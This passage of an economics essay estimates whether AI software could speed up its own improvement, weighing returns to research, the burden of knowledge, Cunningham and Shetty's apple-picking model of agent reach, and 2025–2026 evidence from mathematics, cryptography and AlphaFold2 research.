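A return slightly above one would produce growth far short of an explosion. The table shows how long AI software would take to become about 1,000 times more efficient if the first doubling took six months, AI did all the research, λ were 1 and hardware stayed fixed.

| Return r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
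| 0.45 | 2.33 | about 1,800 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 4.1 years |
| 2.52 | 0.66 | 1.4 years |

The first and last rows use the two ends of Tadepalli's interval for the efficiency return. We therefore cannot tell from present data whether a thousandfold improvement would take less than two years or more than a thousand years.

Near the threshold, however, the exact value of r matters much less. Tadepalli suggests that regulators could prevent self-sustaining acceleration by limiting efficiency gains, and calculates that a 6 percent reduction in the efficiency return would be enough at the central estimate. In this example, that reduction would lengthen the time needed for a thousandfold improvement only from 4.1 to 5 years. A policy meant to give society more time would need to lower r well below one.

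Progress that fizzles can also be fast at first. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, AI software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to recent yearly progress in the best AI systems, including gains from more and better hardware. But this progress would start from systems that could already do all AI research.

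Growing hardware would make the feedback more powerful even if r stayed below one. If hardware grows by n percent a year, the number of AI researchers grows with both hardware and software, and software efficiency settles at a growth rate of:

g = λn / (β − λ) = n × r / (1 − r)

With hardware growing by 20 percent a year and an r of 0.8, software would improve by 80 percent a year. Without the feedback from better software, research effort would grow by only 20 percent a year and software would improve by 16 percent. Rising difficulty would still prevent progress from accelerating forever, but better software would supply most of the additional research effort needed to sustain it.

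Genewein and colleagues suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that the growing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly. This could be true even if r is slightly below one, as long as companies keep adding hardware. It would be much less plausible if r were 0.3, because software would then improve by less than 9 percent a year while hardware grew by 20 percent.

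## Asking whether results about human researchers carry over to AI

Economists measured β using data on human research. Using their figures to forecast AI assumes that research productivity fell because the subjects got harder. Part of the fall could instead have come from the researchers. If each generation of scientists needed longer to reach the frontier of their field, measured β would be high even where the discoveries themselves were no harder than before.

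Some of the reasons new ideas get harder to find clearly lie in the subject being studied. People can make each discovery only once, and they tend to make the easy ones first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that AI developers have already had the gains from removing duplicated text from their training data and from balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from. Neither people nor AI can get those gains again. Other reasons come from human limits. A scientist needs many years of education, can master only a small part of a subject, and loses time coordinating with colleagues.

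Suppose that, for purely human reasons, the useful work each researcher does falls as A^(−b). The growth equation becomes:

g = δ (S A^(−b))^λ A^(−β₀) = δ S^λ A^(−(β₀ + λb))

Here β₀ is the difficulty that comes from the subject itself. An economist who counts researchers in the usual way measures β₀ + λb and can't separate the two parts. If λ is 1, the measured β is 3 and b is 1, β₀ is 2. For an AI without the human handicap, a thousandfold increase in cumulative effort would improve the technology about 32-fold instead of 10-fold.

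### The burden of knowledge

New ideas get harder for human researchers to find mainly because of what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the "burden of knowledge". Researchers have to learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn than the last. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but narrow specialists have to work in teams.

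*As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* (Jones 2010) reports that journals published 941,000 articles in 2006 and that the yearly total was doubling about every 13 years. A scientist who read 200 articles a year would have covered about 0.02 percent of the 2006 total. At the same rate of growth, that share would halve by 2019.

He then looked at the ages at which people do their important work:

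| Group | Event | Rise in average age, per century |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize winners | Highest degree | 4.1 years |
| Nobel Prize winners | Prize-winning work | 5.8 years |
| Great inventors | Best-known breakthrough | 4.9 years |
| US patent holders | First patent | 6.6 years |

The patent figure comes from only 14 years of data, from 1985 to 1999, during which the average age rose by less than a year. About half of the rise in age for prize-winning work and great inventions occurred because scientists as a group were getting older. The rest came from a steep fall in major achievements by people in their twenties and early thirties.

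Two historical episodes suggest that training is the cause. The world wars interrupted many young scientists' education, and those scientists finished their degrees and did their best work unusually late. The quantum revolution in physics between 1900 and 1927 made much of the older knowledge less necessary. Physicists began to finish their doctorates and make great discoveries at younger ages, while those ages kept rising in other fields. The ages in physics rose again once quantum mechanics was established and had its own literature.

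Specialisation is harder to measure, but changing fields seems to reduce the influence of a scientist's work more than it used to. In the lecture *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) describes a study that compared how far researchers moved from their previous work with how influential the new work was. Papers further from a researcher's own field had less influence in the 1970s, and the difference was larger in the 1990s and larger again in the 2010s. The results for patents were the same.

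Teams have grown too, by 15 to 20 percent a decade, according to Washington Monthly's account of Jones's research. *Against the burden of knowledge*, an essay that disputes the theory, accepts that it offers one simple explanation for older authors, larger teams and narrower careers. But each trend could have its own cause. Universities may have added years of temporary posts for reasons unrelated to knowledge, and scientists may have become more generous in listing authors.

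These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of β might not apply to an AI. If teams grew by 15 to 20 percent a decade from the 1930s to the 2000s, they ended up 2.7 to 3.6 times as large. If the larger teams produced nothing better than the small ones had, team size would explain a 2.7- to 3.6-fold fall in output per researcher, out of the 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy. The remaining fall would imply a β between about 2.2 and 2.5, instead of 3.4.

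Even that probably attributes too much to teams, because they now produce most high-impact ideas and one scientist can belong to several teams. Longer training adds little, since it takes perhaps a sixth out of a 40-year career and most of the training years fall outside research budgets. But team size doesn't capture the discoveries that nobody makes because no one knows both of the fields involved. So the burden of knowledge may be a substantial part of β, though on this evidence most of the difficulty would remain for an AI.

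A reduction of this size would matter most where AI research is close to being able to speed itself up, because cutting the difficulty by a quarter would raise a return to research from 0.8 to about 1.07.

### What an AI gains by reading everything

Benjamin Jones compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. Opening a door takes time and money, and most rooms are worthless. People search near the doors they already know, because there they can use their expertise to judge which rooms are promising. An AI model that has learned from nearly all available text can search along the whole corridor and combine ideas from fields that no single person has mastered.

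An AI model also doesn't have to relearn everything each generation. If the literature doubles, the company training it has to pay for a longer training run, while every human student may need another year of study.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) gives the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind program that learned from the known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones. Chemists must still make each proposed material, measure its properties and find a use for it. Jones therefore makes the effect of AI on any field depend on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the other tasks hold it back. AI's ability to read quickly mainly improves how well it does some of the tasks.

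Researchers also know things that nobody has written down. Experienced chemists know how a reaction looks when it is about to fail, and few of them publish their failures. An AI has read more than any chemist, but it may know less about these things than a careful graduate student.

### When more researchers are no substitute for better ones

An AI that escapes the burden of knowledge could still be a worse researcher than the people it replaces. The idea production function doesn't account for this, because research effort S is a single total in which enough weak researchers equal a strong one. That assumption is reasonable for testing a list of chemical compounds, but much less reasonable for finding a new theory, as the comparison between Alec Radford and a crowd of first-year students suggested.

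Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, replace the single total with a model of an apple tree. Each apple is a possible discovery. People can pick apples at any height, but slowly. AI agents pick much faster and can't reach above a certain height. The share of apples still on the tree is:

share left = h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−r_H x_H)

The symbols are:

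- h, the agent's reach: the share of discoveries that it can make at all.
- x_H and x_A, the amounts spent on people and on agents.
- r_H and r_A, the rates at which a unit of spending on people or agents finds the discoveries within their reach.

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the other covers the high apples, which only people pick. Without any human work, x_H is zero and the equation becomes:

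share left = h e^(−r_A x_A) + (1 − h)

As spending on agents grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the share of discoveries left approaches 1 − h. If h is 0.6, there are 40 percent of discoveries that agents will never make at any level of spending.

Suppose also that agents are ten times as fast as people for the same money, with r_A at 1 and r_H at 0.1. The table shows the share of discoveries made with each budget. The last column gives the share under the best split of the money between agents and people.

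| Budget | Agents alone | People alone | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 10% | 38% |
| 5 | 60% | 39% | 65% |
| 10 | 60% | 63% | 79% |
| 20 | 60% | 86% | 92% |

Agents are far ahead at first, but people overtake them at a budget of about 9.2 units. The best plan is to spend the first 2.6 units on agents, by which point they have picked most of the apples they can reach, and the rest on people. Spending on agents still improves the final result, because people would pick the same low apples at ten times the cost.

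We can also express the agent's limit as an amount of human work. People working alone leave a share e^(−r_H x_H), which equals 1 − h when:

x_H = ln(1 / (1 − h)) / r_H

When h is 0.6, this is again 9.2, so unlimited agent effort is worth 9.2 units of human effort. For agents to be worth twice as much, their reach, h, would have to rise to 0.84, because two rounds that each leave 40 percent of what remains would together leave 16 percent.

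The value of 9.2 stays the same if people have picked for years before the agents arrive, but the agents then find fewer apples. If people have already made half of the discoveries, agents with a reach of 0.6 can make 60 percent of the rest, for a total of 80 percent. So an AI could improve on the best human work in a field and still have a much shorter reach than people do.

Cunningham and Shetty connect this with the usual growth model by treating technology as a power of cumulative effort, measured in units of human work. Suppose people have already put 100 units of work into a field with a β of 3. In their model, unlimited agent effort adds the equivalent of 9.2 units and improves the technology by only about 3 percent. In the standard model, it would improve the technology without limit. Even with the same β, the two models therefore give very different predictions of what a company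 gains by running a million more copies of the same AI.

### Why the limit applies to one model and not to the next

The ceiling at h applies to a particular AI model and the software that developers build around it, and the next model may reach higher. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to progress in jumps, with each new model quickly picking the apples newly within reach and then stalling. Seeing one model stall gives a sceptic very little evidence about where the next one will stall.

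This doesn't guarantee that successors eventually reach everything. In a simple extension of the model, the tree is AI research, and the apples that agents pick make the next generation taller. Suppose each extra point of reach exposes enough new improvements to raise the next model's reach by 0.8 points. An initial gain of 2 points then leads to further gains of 1.6, 1.28 and so on, for a total of only 10 points including the first 2. If each point instead leads to 1.2 more, the gains grow, and the agents can pass the height that people reach. The outcome depends on how many useful improvements lie just above the agents' present reach, which nobody has measured.

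The sharp boundary is the least realistic assumption in the model. An agent may have a very small chance of solving a hard problem rather than none. If each attempt costs $10 and succeeds one time in 10,000, a company that spends $100,000 has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds one time in ten billion, the same chance costs $100 billion. Which problems the agent can solve in practice then depends on the budget, and more attempts can partly make up for lower ability. But this works only if someone can cheaply tell the one correct answer from the thousands of wrong ones.

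The model also assumes that human discoveries don't open up new discoveries for agents to make, although Cunningham and Shetty expect that they do in practice. It treats agents as plentiful, and Tadepalli objects that this leaves out efficiency.

A more awkward problem is that Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as one that an agent can pick, which makes it true by definition that AI picks only low apples. Testing the model requires deciding how high an apple is before an agent tries to pick it, perhaps by measuring how long good researchers have tried and failed.

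### The record in early 2026

Much of the evidence up to the spring of 2026 fitted the view that AI agents were finding the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty describe a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Four of the recent records involved AI, and two of the AI contributions saved about 1 percent each, by replacing slow code with standard library calls or by merging two operations. Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest, had saved 21 percent, and developers later used it to train several large AI models.

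The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a similar problem for two days. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training 11 percent faster. Karpathy had worked on the same code by hand and missed all of them. But most of the changes adjusted existing settings, and Karpathy found that agents were hesitant with open-ended ideas.

Mathematics looked similar. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had been very good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" in a long list left by Paul Erdős. AI had helped solve about fifty, and some six hundred were still open. Tao compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person, in a landscape of walls. They had cleared the lowest walls, and a better model might clear a few more. The tools were poor at partial progress, such as finding an intermediate step that mathematicians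 could build on.

From evidence like this, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could advance a well-studied optimisation problem as far as a professional could in a week to a month, and would then get stuck. Running the agent again would not produce another month's worth of progress.

### Problems that had resisted people for decades

Later results are much harder to call easy. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had worked on the question for 80 years. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

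In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The statement concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their definitions differ only in some plus and minus signs. There is a method for computing the determinant in a number of steps that grows moderately with the size of the table, and the new proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent. In the same month, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

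AI also improved quickly on problems with known answers. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics questions. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 percent of a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It solved the only question in the tier that no AI had yet solved.

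Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model working with one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was meant to be safe from quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of its keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, roughly a researcher's annual pay. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

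If we judge difficulty by how long people had failed, these were some of the hardest problems. Tao's remark was accurate about the models of its time, and it allowed for this kind of change. The sequence also fits Cunningham and Shetty's prediction of jumps. Two companies proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day, as we would expect if a new generation of models had just become able to solve the problem, although the company that published later may have learned from the other that a proof was possible.

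It is less clear whether the new models succeeded because they were better or because companies ran them for longer, since both changed at once. The HAWK attack is some evidence that they were better, because a year's pay is small compared with the cost of two years of review by specialists. A direct test would be to give an older model a thousand times the budget on a problem that a newer model has solved. If it still failed, that would favour the apple-picking model over one that adds up researchers.

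### What decades of failure can tell us

These cases also show that human failure is weak evidence of a ceiling. Suppose an open problem has a 50 percent chance of being impossible for any researcher, and otherwise has a 1 percent chance of being solved each year. Even if it is solvable, there is a 61 percent chance that nobody solves it in 50 years. Fifty years of failure therefore raises the probability that it is impossible only from 50 to 62 percent.

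People had failed to settle the unit distance conjecture, VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis because of limits in their methods, time or abilities, not because the answers were beyond any researcher. A person might have solved each of them eventually, so the proofs don't establish that AI can make discoveries that people never could. But they do make it unreasonable to treat the fact that a problem has long been unsolved as evidence of a limit that AI would share.

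We can't turn this into a general success rate, because companies seldom report their failures. A company that announces five solved problems may have tried six or five thousand. Its AI's success rate on famous problems would be 83 percent or 0.1 percent, but the announcement would be the same. Tao's figures are more useful because the Erdős list includes the problems that AI had not solved. AI had solved about fifty out of 650 by then, a success rate of around 8 percent.

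FrontierMath also counts failures, but it includes only questions that their writers could answer. A score of 97.6 percent therefore compares AI with those writers and doesn't measure how it would do on problems that may have no solution. Epoch AI also revised the tier between the two scores, which could explain part of the rise from 5 to 97.6 percent, but hardly all of it.

Data on costs are even scarcer. Without knowing how much effort each result took, nobody can calculate the research productivity of AI or fit a β to it. The HAWK figure is an exception, but it covers a single result and leaves out the researcher's time, the training of the model and any failed attempts on other systems. To learn whether ideas get harder to find for AI, we would need the cost of the tenth attack of this kind as well as the first.

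Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject. Laboratory experiments don't slow it down, and a computer can check a proof line by line, as it did for both proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Thousands of wrong proofs therefore do little harm if the model also produces a right one. An economist with thousands of theories of inflation has no such check, and a doctor can't try thousands of treatments on patients to see which one works.

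### What happened after AlphaFold2

Biology offers a test under more ordinary conditions. Before AlphaFold2, finding a protein's structure took months or years of laboratory work and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, biologists gained access to predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. If predicting structures had been the main obstacle in the field, research on previously unstudied proteins should have expanded rapidly.

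*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) follows about 530,000 proteins. Its June draft, which preceded the November 2026 working paper, compares proteins for which AlphaFold2 made confident predictions with those for which it did not. When confident predictions fully covered a protein, laboratories deposited 41 percent more experimental structures than they otherwise would have. The increase was 64 percent for proteins that already had an experimental structure, but laboratories did not deposit more first structures of unsolved proteins. The first structures they deposited tended to be of close relatives of known proteins, and entirely new shapes became less common.

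The burden of knowledge would lead us to hope for a different pattern. AlphaFold2 had learned from far more structures than any biologist could remember, yet it drew experiments towards areas that were already well studied. Its predictions are best where scientists have already done the most work, and a good prediction makes the next experiment on a protein cheaper.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, reached a more encouraging result. They found that the overall number of experimental protein structures hardly changed, but that basic research on what proteins do and which diseases they affect rose by 15 to 40 percent for proteins without an earlier structure, relative to proteins that had one. Early drug research on the same proteins did not increase in the first three years.

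The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Suppose laboratories used to deposit 100 structures of well-predicted proteins and 100 of poorly predicted ones, and now deposit 117 and 83. The first group has gained 41 percent relative to the second, but the total is still 200. Predicted structures also let biologists write more papers about an unfamiliar protein without determining its structure by experiment.

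Innovation Growth Lab (2025) finds that researchers who build on AlphaFold2 submit 45 to 49 percent more structures, which tend to be more unusual. This is weaker evidence of the tool's effect, since ambitious laboratories may have adopted it sooner. Publications rose much less, by 2.5 percent for individual researchers.

AlphaFold2 is a specialised tool from several years ago, and it did not choose the experiments. A general AI that plans research could choose to study the unfamiliar proteins first. But later models will learn partly from the experiments that laboratories are choosing now. If those experiments stay close to what is already known, the next models may improve a great deal on familiar proteins and very little on the rest.

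### Measuring reach directly

Companies could settle much of this by publishing their failed attempts as well as their successes. Suppose a company gave one model a fixed list of 600 open problems and reported the total solved each time it doubled the budget. If the totals were 50, 58, 60 and 60, the model would be close to the limit of what it could solve, and running more copies would help little. If they were 50, 70, 90 and 110, each additional problem would be getting more expensive with no sign of a limit, much as happens with human researchers.

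Repeating the exercise with the next model would show how fast AI's reach was growing. It would still be hard to tell which problems had no solution, but the cost of each success would give the first estimate of β based on AI rather than human researchers.
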